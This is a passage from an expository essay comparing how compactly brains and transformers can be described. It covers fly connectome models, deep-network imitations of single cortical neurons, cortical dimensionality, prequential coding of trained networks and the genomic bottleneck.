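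Shiu and colleagues contrast their model's single free parameter with the 734 in the visual model. They had far less to fit, but their model takes more numbers to describe. Running it requires the whole connectome and a predicted transmitter for each neuron, which together take millions of numbers. The visual model needs only 3,693 because its columns repeat.

The whole-brain model can still help researchers find a short account of one behaviour. Mild activation of the sugar neurons reaches 45 of the 127,400 neurons. For grooming, only three neurons, besides the output itself, reduced the output's activity by more than 20 percent when removed from the model, and earlier experiments had already implicated cells of those types. These short accounts resemble the pruned circuits that Gao and colleagues found in sparse transformers, and they have the same limit, because each behaviour needs a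 separate account.

### What repeats in a fly and in a transformer

A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, which is the obvious counterpart to the fly's columns. GPT-2 small handles up to 1,024 positions, and its blocks contain 85 million weights. A wiring diagram with separate units for every position would show each of those weights 1,024 times, for a total of 87 billion connections. The saving from repetition is therefore about 1,000-fold, similar to the fly's 720-fold.

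GPT-2's file stores each of its 124 million parameters only once, whereas a count of the fly's connections includes every copy. A fair comparison would count connections that repeat across the fly's columns only once too. Counted this way, the visual model has 2,355 distinct connections, and describing them takes 3,693 numbers. Some of those numbers need few bits, since a sign takes only one bit and synapse counts are whole numbers, but little or no compression remains. Nearly all the saving in the fly comes from removing copies that a transformer's parameter list doesn't contain.

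Cell types could allow further compression, but only where a type has many members. If both optic lobes resemble the model, its 64 types cover about 91,000 of the fly's neurons. The other 48,000 or so belong to more than 8,300 types, an average of about six neurons each. The worm's average is 2.6. Transformers have no designed equivalent, because the architecture doesn't sort the 3,072 units in a GPT-2 MLP into types.

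Columns also differ from token positions in how they exchange information. In the visual model, a neuron always receives input from the same neighbouring columns, with the same number of synapses from each, whereas an attention head computes which positions to read from for each text. The fly's optic lobe is therefore closer to a convolutional network such as InceptionV1 than to a transformer.

Linear algebra doesn't separate the two systems as clearly as one might expect. The visual model's only nonlinearity is the one in a ReLU network. If its input is constant and its voltages have settled, one can freeze its on/off pattern $D$, as in a ReLU layer. With $W$ for the connection strengths and $b$ for the resting voltages plus the input, the voltages are

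$$V=(I-WD)^{-1}b=b+WD\,b+(WD)^2\,b+\cdots,$$

provided that the sum converges. This is a path expansion, with one term for each number of steps through the circuit. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses related methods on a model of the whole fly brain and finds that small, nearly independent groups of neurons describe its activity best. It notes that researchers still have to stimulate real neurons to learn how far signals spread beyond such groups.

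Expansions of this kind are exact for the fly models, but the models only approximate the fly. GPT-2's equations define GPT-2, so expanding them introduces no error until something is left out. In the fly, replacing a living cell with one voltage and a few constants already introduces an error, and its size depends on how much a single neuron can compute.

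## A single cortical neuron: how large a model it takes to imitate one cell

A unit in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs computes a weighted sum of 768 numbers, adds a bias and applies the same activation function as every other unit, so 769 numbers describe what it computes. A pyramidal neuron, the most common type of neuron in the mammalian cortex, is far more complicated. It has thousands of synapses along its branching dendrites, which also contain ion channels that open or close depending on the local voltage. The NMDA receptor, a channel at many excitatory synapses, lets in little current unless its synapse is active and the membrane around it is already excited, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of its neighbours.

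*Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (2024) compares the two kinds of unit. If the inputs $\xi_i$ are zero or one, the simple unit with weights $W_i$ and threshold $T$ outputs

$$\hat\sigma=\Theta\Big(\sum_i W_i\,\xi_i-T\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ is one for positive numbers and zero for negative ones. The branched unit applies a nonlinear function $g$ to the sum on each branch $l$ before adding the branches together:

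$$\hat\sigma=\Theta\Big(\sum_l g\Big(\sum_i W_{li}\,\xi_{li}\Big)-\theta\Big).$$

This is a small neural network with one hidden unit per branch. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's output takes a network with at least two layers. The review also cites experiments in which certain calcium channels let a dendrite compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both. No weighted sum with a threshold can do that, for the same reason that no table of skip-trigrams could solve the task with texts such as "A C Q" and "B D Q".

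### Training a network to predict a simulated cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) investigated how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one pyramidal neuron. They used a detailed simulation of a cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, published by Etay Hay and colleagues in 2011, which follows the cell's reconstructed shape and includes 12 kinds of ion channel. Beniaguev and colleagues put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each of 639 dendritic segments, activated these 1,278 inputs at random, and recorded the voltage and spikes at the cell body. They then trained networks to predict from the same inputs whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

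Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters to the recent past at every moment, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 percent of the variance in voltage. Its area under the curve (AUC) for spikes, the probability that it rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random one without, was 0.9911. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' institute, ELSC, gives the size as 600 to 900 artificial neurons.

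A model with an AUC of 0.99 can still produce more false positives than correct spike predictions, because spikes are rare. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for every spike, so wrongly predicting a spike in 0.2 percent of them produces about two false positives per real spike.

The network needed most of its depth because of the NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913. A single hidden unit still wasn't enough, so other mechanisms in the dendrites also matter. A separate test modeled one branch of a mouse neuron with nine synapses and NMDA receptors included. Four hidden units predicted the peak voltage at the cell body with a correlation of 0.99. The interactions within one branch are thus fairly simple, and imitating a cell takes a large network only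 when many branches combine them.

### The same cell in 8,104 numbers

Beniaguev and colleagues warn that the size of their network is only an upper bound, since their training might have missed a smaller one that works. One of their own tests shows that such a bound can be far too high. They trained a network to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model like the cells in the spiking model of the fly's brain, in which the effect of each input decays exponentially. The network needed only one hidden unit, but that unit had a separate weight for each of 100 inputs at each of 80 past milliseconds, or 8,000 weights. The integrate-and-fire model needs only a strength for each input and a few constants. The network used so many more because it had no built-in way to represent exponential decay.

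In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) built the decay into their model, which has a handful of memory units that each lose a fixed fraction of their value every millisecond. A unit with a time constant of 25 milliseconds keeps 96 percent of its value each millisecond. A small MLP takes the inputs and the current memory and computes what to add to the memory. A version called Branch-ELM first sums the inputs along each dendritic branch, so the MLP receives one number per branch.

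All the models in the table reach an AUC of about 0.991 on the data that Beniaguev and colleagues released.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | 208 |
| Leaky-memory neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 6 |

So the choice of model accounts for a factor of more than 1,000 in the cell's apparent complexity. It also affects the apparent depth, because the leaky-memory neuron has only one hidden layer, which it reuses every millisecond. But a weighted sum is still too simple to describe the cell. Accuracy dropped significantly when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, and the model needed 10 to 20 memory units, many more than traditional simple neuron models have.

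Branch-ELM uses information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrite, and it performs worse if their order is scrambled. Recording the order of 1,278 inputs takes about 11,000 bits, equivalent to about 700 16-bit parameters, so including it hardly changes the comparison.

Specifying the simulated neuron may take even fewer than 8,104 numbers. The simulation can be reproduced exactly from its equations, its channel densities and the shape of its dendrites. The shape takes about 1,900 numbers if each of the 639 segments needs a length, a diameter and a record of where it attaches. But running the simulation means solving thousands of coupled differential equations, and the trained convolutional network is several orders of magnitude faster.

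The length of a description of many cells depends on which of these numbers differ between neurons. An even smaller Branch-ELM has 5,329 parameters, of which 2,925 are synaptic weights. The remaining roughly 2,400 describe how the cell combines and remembers its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning changes only the synapses, while the deeper layers of the imitation represent fixed properties of the cell. If all neurons of one type shared those properties, a description could include them once, and each additional cell would need only its synaptic strengths, much like a unit in an artificial network. Differences in the shapes of their dendrites would require more numbers for each cell.

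None of these models is as easy to understand as the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the nerve impulse. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* cites those equations, which have four variables, as a theory short enough to simulate in one's head. But they describe one patch of membrane, and a pyramidal neuron joins hundreds of such patches with different channels. *Model reduction as interpretability*, an essay by someone who has worked on neuron models, reports that complete models were too complex to interpret but that a version restricted to one condition made sense. Attribution graphs similarly simplify a language model by covering one prompt at a time.

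### What an imitation of a simulation leaves open

Both imitations were tested only against a simulation, not a living pyramidal neuron. If the simulation leaves out something that affects a real cell's spikes, both imitations leave it out, and their accuracy scores can't reveal the error. The inputs were random. The journal version reports that the convolutional network still predicted the simulation well on inputs far outside its training data, but this doesn't show how much of the cell's ability a brain uses. An animal's synapses might mostly be active in patterns that a much simpler model could handle.

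Later work has mostly continued to imitate simulated neurons. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) replaces the dendrites with a learned network that supplies their combined current to a model of the cell body. The hybrid closely matched the voltage of the detailed simulation, so predicting what happens at the cell body doesn't require modeling every branch separately. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) studies simulated neurons that perform tasks. The neurons used nonlinear processes spread across the dendrites for harder tasks, and removing those processes or the branching structure markedly impaired performance. This shows that dendrites can be useful for such tasks, but not that real neurons are trained to do them.

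Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a comparison in which networks of every depth tested predicted a simulated human neuron less accurately than a simulated rat neuron. It attributes the difference to larger, more complex dendrites and steeper NMDA effects. *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a Hebrew University press release about research on this question, suggests that the secret may lie in the power of a single brain cell. That goes well beyond the evidence, because the review's comparison measures complexity by how well a convolutional network can imitate a cell, and such a network needed over 1,000 times as many parameters as Branch-ELM to imitate the rat neuron.

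In the Scientific American article *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, Halilovic (2026) describes recordings from living animals in which dendrites sometimes preserved traces of past activity or became active before the cell body. The neuroscientist Attila Losonczy thinks dendrites may serve as local memory devices. That would fit the leaky-memory model, which needs several memory units, although nobody has matched those units to particular dendrites.

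### Whether a summary of many cells needs the dendrites

A description of a whole population of neurons might be able to leave out what happens inside each cell. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) discusses models that predict a neuron's activity from the simultaneous activity of relatively few other recorded neurons, each contributing separately. The models explained more than 90 percent of the entropy of a neuron's output in mouse recordings and 62 percent in *C. elegans*.

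Dehghani objects that a simple fit at this scale doesn't show that the cells compute simply. His example is a neuron with two branches and three inputs on each, which fires with probability

$$P=0.06+0.40\,(x_1x_2x_3+x_4x_5x_6).$$

A branch contributes only if all three of its inputs are active. A model that gives each of the six inputs a separate effect captures 55 percent of the information they carry about the output. The same kind of model captures 81 percent when the measurements are one variable per branch, and 99 percent when the only measurement is a single variable at the cell body. The neuron follows the same rule in all three cases. The percentage rises because coarser measurements lose the information that depends on combinations of variables faster than they lose the rest.

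The 90 percent in the mouse result can't be high merely because little information survived the measurement. As Dehghani points out, it is a share of the neuron's total entropy, not of the information that survived. But the recorded neurons needn't be the cell's own inputs. Two neurons that receive the same signals can predict each other well, however complicated their dendrites are. Such predictions are good enough for summarizing undisturbed activity, but a researcher who wants to know what happens after blocking NMDA receptors needs a model that includes those receptors.

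A few complex cells might also replace many simple ones. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, connected leaky-memory neurons into networks that predict the next character of Wikipedia text. For a fixed number of parameters, the best networks fell between the extremes of many simple neurons and a few very complex ones. When the number of parameters quadrupled, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25. Counting units is a poor way to compare a brain with a transformer, because a network can have the same number of parameters in many small units or fewer large ones.

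### How many dimensions cortical activity has

In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues published recordings of more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at natural images. They computed the principal components of the responses. As *The fractal brain* recounts, the variance of the $n$th component fell off as a power law,

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1. A power law falls slowly, and there is no point at which the remaining components suddenly become negligible. The virtual weights in the one-layer language model had no natural cutoff either.

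If $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and there are 2,800 components, one for each image in the set, the first ten hold 34 percent of the variance, and reaching 90 percent takes about 1,200. If each component instead had half the variance of the one before, the first ten would hold 99.9 percent. A table of 10,000 neurons' responses to 2,800 images has 28 million entries. Storing 1,200 components takes 15.4 million numbers, so this method shrinks the table by less than half and still loses a tenth of the variance.

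Activity in motor cortex looks much simpler. While a monkey repeats a few reaching movements, about ten components typically capture most of the variance. The immobilized worm's activity, which follows a loop, looks even simpler.

The task may explain much of this difference. If a monkey reaches for eight targets, averaging each neuron's activity for each target gives eight points, which can span at most seven dimensions after centring, even with a million neurons. Following the activity over time adds more points, but during a smooth movement the activity changes little from one moment to the next, so few of the points are independent.

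The mouse data show the same limit. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalyses them with a method that can also detect curved, low-dimensional structure. It estimates about 150 dimensions for the full set of 2,800 images but only about 15 for a random 32 of them, in the same neurons. The paper's other analyses also suggest that stimulus complexity is a main influence on the measured dimension. A few repeated reaches are therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions a monkey's motor cortex uses over a day of climbing, feeding and grooming. The number might still be lower than in visual cortex, but testing that requires more varied movements.

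The slow decline seen in mice also appears in primates. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a power law with an exponent close to 1 in the visual cortex of macaques, but cautions that the data cover only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that earlier studies of people and monkeys focused on the components with the most variance and so missed much of how the cortex represents images.

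High-dimensional activity needs a long linear summary, but it may still have a short description of another kind. A perfect copying table in the one-layer transformer would have rank 50,000, yet one sentence describes it. Similarly, the responses of a bank of edge detectors, one for every position, orientation and size, could span thousands of dimensions, yet a few lines of code could generate the whole bank.

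## Genome and training code: compressing the recipe instead of the result

A few pages of code are enough to train a network that recognizes objects. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) conclude that neuroscientists should likewise look for short descriptions of the rules by which a brain develops and learns. They doubt that either a finished brain or a trained network can be described so briefly.

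### Why the finished network might not compress

A programmer can define an object-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can learn to understand. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can inspect them all, but nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog without referring to the weights. Lillicrap and Kording argue that, at least so far, people have needed a compact description to understand such a system, and the code is the only one they have.

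They explain the difference by where the information comes from. The code contains very little of it. Most of it comes from the training data, which reflects a world full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but no newborn does. People recognize roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know many such facts about each. Any system that performs as well has to store about as much information, so a much shorter version would perform worse. The argument that a model of all human writing must encode a great deal about the world depends on the same premise.

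Lillicrap and Kording expect brains to be just as hard to summarize, because brains learn from the same world by changing their synapses. They are more hopeful about summarizing anatomy, cell types and learning rules, because DNA limits how complicated those can be. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits (750 megabytes), and much of it is redundant or unrelated to the brain.

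If Lillicrap and Kording are right, transformers have no advantage over brains. They do allow that brains might be easier to understand than artificial networks because of strong modularity, approximate linearity or high noise. They offer no evidence for any of these, and linearity is supposed to favour transformers. Noise would at least shorten a brain's description. If a synapse's random fluctuations had a sixteenth of the variance found across synapses, the formula for quantizing normally distributed weights gives about two bits per synapse, and any further digits would record only noise.

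### Go has short rules but no short strategy

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compressibility with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. Each rule of thumb helps a little, but any short list leaves out others that matter, so books on Go have largely failed to distil the game.

But Go does compress, because its complete rules fit on a page. The program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games, so its weights follow from the rules, a short training program and a random seed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under classical information theory, such weights contain almost no information, even though they take up megabytes and encode superhuman strategy. The Go network resists compression because computing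 its weights from this short source takes thousands of processor-hours, whereas the balloon facts resist it because they have no shorter source.

Finzi and colleagues deal with this by limiting computing time. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, they choose the one that gives the data $X$ the shortest two-part description,

$$|P| + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

and call the length $|P|$ of the winning program epiplexity. It can grow when computing time is short. In one experiment, they trained transformers to predict the later states of a row of binary cells, where each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. With little computing power, the best models predicted the final row directly, and their estimated descriptions grew as they learned more of the moving patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain amount of computing, a model that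 worked through the intermediate rows did better. The estimated description then suddenly became much shorter, probably because the model had learned the rule itself.

A large network can therefore have a short description if its data do. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove a version of this for data generated by a short program, such as one that checks whether a number is prime. Of all the networks that fit $n$ examples drawn from the numbers up to $N$, the one with the shortest description misclassifies a new number with probability at most of order $\ln N/n$. The theorem covers only this shortest network, which ordinary training doesn't search for.

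### Facts and the mechanism that uses them

The mechanism that uses a model's stored facts might compress even where the facts don't. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on invented biographies. A faithful description of those models would have to include every birth date they had stored, which no formula could predict, but an account of how they get from a name to a birth date might fit on a page.

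Lillicrap and Kording's argument is convincing for a description that must perform the network's task, but it doesn't rule out a short account of the mechanism that leaves out the facts. They suggest dividing a theory of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data, and one could try to divide a trained network the same way. But the two may not separate cleanly. Allen-Zhu and Li found the stored knowledge spread through the layers, and in a network that recognizes cats, it isn't obvious which weights hold facts and which hold the procedure.

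Less information about the world ends up in the weights than the argument might lead readers to expect. Finzi and colleagues estimated that a model can learn only a tiny fraction of the information in text, chess games and small images as structure. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values, which never becomes part of the model. Text had the most learnable structure of the three.

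A description can be useful without being complete. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore its individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording grant that a similarly lossy model of eye movements, for example, might predict them well enough for some practical purpose. They expect the analogy to fail for harder tasks, because gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces from the animal's whole life. I think they are right about a model that has to recognize 30,000 kinds of objects. But the bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues described was enough to correctly predict that the model would fail on long lists, even though the circuit can't write Python.

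### Why the training data count

Anyone with a transformer's training code, its data and its random seed could in principle regenerate every weight, provided that the hardware also did the arithmetic in the same order. The weights therefore can't need a longer description than these ingredients together:

$$L(\theta)\le L(\text{code})+L(\text{data})+L(\text{seed})+\text{a constant}.$$

A compressed description of a trained network has to include the training data as well as the code. The same 100 lines produce one network from photographs of birds and a different one from X-rays, so the code alone describes a whole family of networks. Those lines also depend on other software, and *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) bounds the code's length by the source code plus all the libraries and supporting software needed to run it.

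The recipe can be longer than the result if it includes the raw training data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, has 50,000 training images that take up about 1.2 billion bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) puts the weights of one good classifier for these images at 428 million bits.

Prequential coding gives a much lower count. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first example in a code that uses fewer bits for examples to which the network assigns higher probability. Both sides then train on that example, which keeps their networks identical, and repeat the process with the next one. By the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted any weights.

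To estimate the network's share of the message, one subtracts what the same data would have cost if both sides had had the final network from the start. If $P_i$ is the network after $i$ examples, $P_M$ the final one and $z_i$ the example that comes next, the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(z_i)}\right).$$

Suppose that a model trains on four blocks of 1,000 tokens, which take 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits per token to encode, and that the final model would need 4 bits per token throughout. The message takes 24,000 bits, of which 16,000 encode the text. The remaining 8,000 describe the model, regardless of how many weights it has. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this share as the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

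Blier and Ollivier used this method to send the labels of the CIFAR-10 images to a receiver who already had the images. Listing the labels with no model takes 166,000 bits. The prequential code took 45,300 bits for the labels and the network together, and the network classified 93 percent of new images correctly. This code is about 9,400 times shorter than the 428 million bits of raw weights, and 300 times shorter than the best conventionally compressed network in their comparison. These figures exclude the images, the training code and the random seed, which the sender and receiver share in advance.

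The method also quantifies the worst case for Lillicrap and Kording's premise, a network that has memorized randomly assigned labels. No code can shorten such labels, so a description that reproduces them needs essentially all 166,000 bits. But a receiver who has the images could use those bits to rebuild the network by training, so even here the recipe would be about 2,600 times shorter than the weights. This ratio is much smaller for the language models that Morris and colleagues filled to capacity with random text.

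### Rebuilding a network without its original data

The subtraction gives only a rough estimate. Finzi and colleagues point out that both quantities are upper limits, so the difference between them may not be an upper limit. They also note that a program of the estimated length might exist but take far too long to run.

*Requential Coding* (2026) presents a method that avoids both problems. The sender trains a teacher network on the real data and has it generate artificial examples. A second network, the student, trains on these examples, and the length of the message depends only on how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. The sender never has to transmit the unpredictable details of the original text. The receiver can rebuild the student exactly, in a known amount of time. Finzi and colleagues report that the subtraction usually gives a figure several times larger than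 this explicit code.

They also derive how the length of the model's description grows with the amount of training data. If the loss approaches its lower limit as a power law $D^{-\beta}$ in the number of training tokens $D$, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and therefore the description length, is proportional to $D^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=0.3$, ten times as much text makes the description only about five times as long.

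Such a recipe is a compression because it reproduces the network exactly. But it can only be used by running the training again, which produces the same unreadable weights. Lillicrap and Kording value the recipe because an engineer who understands it can change the data or the training objective and get a useful new network. That understanding doesn't help predict what a particular network will do with its next input. Knowing the design and the task is also not enough to tell which mechanism a network uses, as the 100 small networks trained on one group operation showed.

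### What a genome can and can't replay

To regenerate a particular brain, a biologist would need the animal's genome, a living egg to put it in, a record of everything the animal experienced, and some way to repeat the chance events of its development. Only the genome is available as a file. So nobody can calculate a prequential length for a brain, although a short recipe for the brain might exist.

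The genome limits how much of a nervous system's wiring can be inherited, because the instructions for that wiring have to fit in it. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that the inherited part is large, because animals can do so much soon after birth. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt walks within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

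In the worm *C. elegans* this is easy. A table of which of its 302 neurons connect takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. For a human brain Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Naming the target of one synapse takes about 37 bits, so listing all of them takes

$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome therefore can't contain the list. It has to contain rules that produce wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which describes a grid of any size. Shared properties of cell types, like those in the fly's visual model, would save space in the same way.

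Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It guarantees a large compression, but only of what the genome determines. Two newborns with the same genome would presumably differ by chance in many individual synapses. If those differences hardly affect behaviour, a description as long as the genome is enough for a newborn of the species, but a description accurate to the synapse would also have to include them.

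A transformer before training is even easier to describe, since a short program and a random seed produce all its weights, but it can't do anything useful yet. Zador therefore suggests that training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and learning combined. On that view, an animal's counterpart to training data includes its ancestors' experience, which the genome records in compressed form.

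### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a short set of rules can produce a network that works without any learning, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave each neuron in a network a binary label, somewhat like the surface molecules that guide a real neuron's connections. A much smaller network, the "genome", takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the large network.

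They trained the two networks together. In each round, the large network was trained on its task for a while, the small one learned to approximate the resulting weights, and the large network started the next round from that approximation. After 500 rounds, they measured how well the large network performed with the generated weights, before any further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Parameters in the small one | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy with ordinary training |
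|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on either task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the digit network's generated weights, its accuracy fell to that level, so the small network had learned where each weight belongs, not just how large weights typically are. A network that plays the video game BeamRider still started out playing very well after about 3,500-fold compression.

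Part of this success comes from how oversized the large networks were. Blier and Ollivier cite an experiment in which a different digit classifier reached 90 percent accuracy with only 290 adjustable numbers and a random seed that fixed everything else. In a task where a simulated cheetah learns to run, the large network had just 6,092 weights, and the main results used 4.9-fold compression.

The experiments also don't compress an existing network. Because the large network kept restarting from weights the small one could generate, training favoured solutions that compress well. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers have the same limitation. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude only that some networks are both compressible and good at their task, and don't present their method as a realistic model of evolution or development.

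The researchers had hoped that the bottleneck would keep the most general features of a network and discard the rest. The evidence for this is mixed. A network that started from weights generated for handwritten digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Early layers generated for CIFAR-10 helped with photographs of house numbers, where the network reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied the original layer. On CIFAR-10 itself, the generated network had a head start but then learned no faster than usual.

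None of these networks was a language model, and a bottleneck this narrow would be a problem for a model that stores many facts. Suppose a model stores 2 bits of facts per parameter, as some of Allen-Zhu and Li's did. A generator with a hundredth as many parameters, at 16 bits each, could hold at most 0.16 bits for every parameter of the model. It might reproduce the mechanism for looking up facts, but more than 90 percent of the facts would have to come from somewhere else, just as a person's knowledge of balloons comes from experience rather than the genome.
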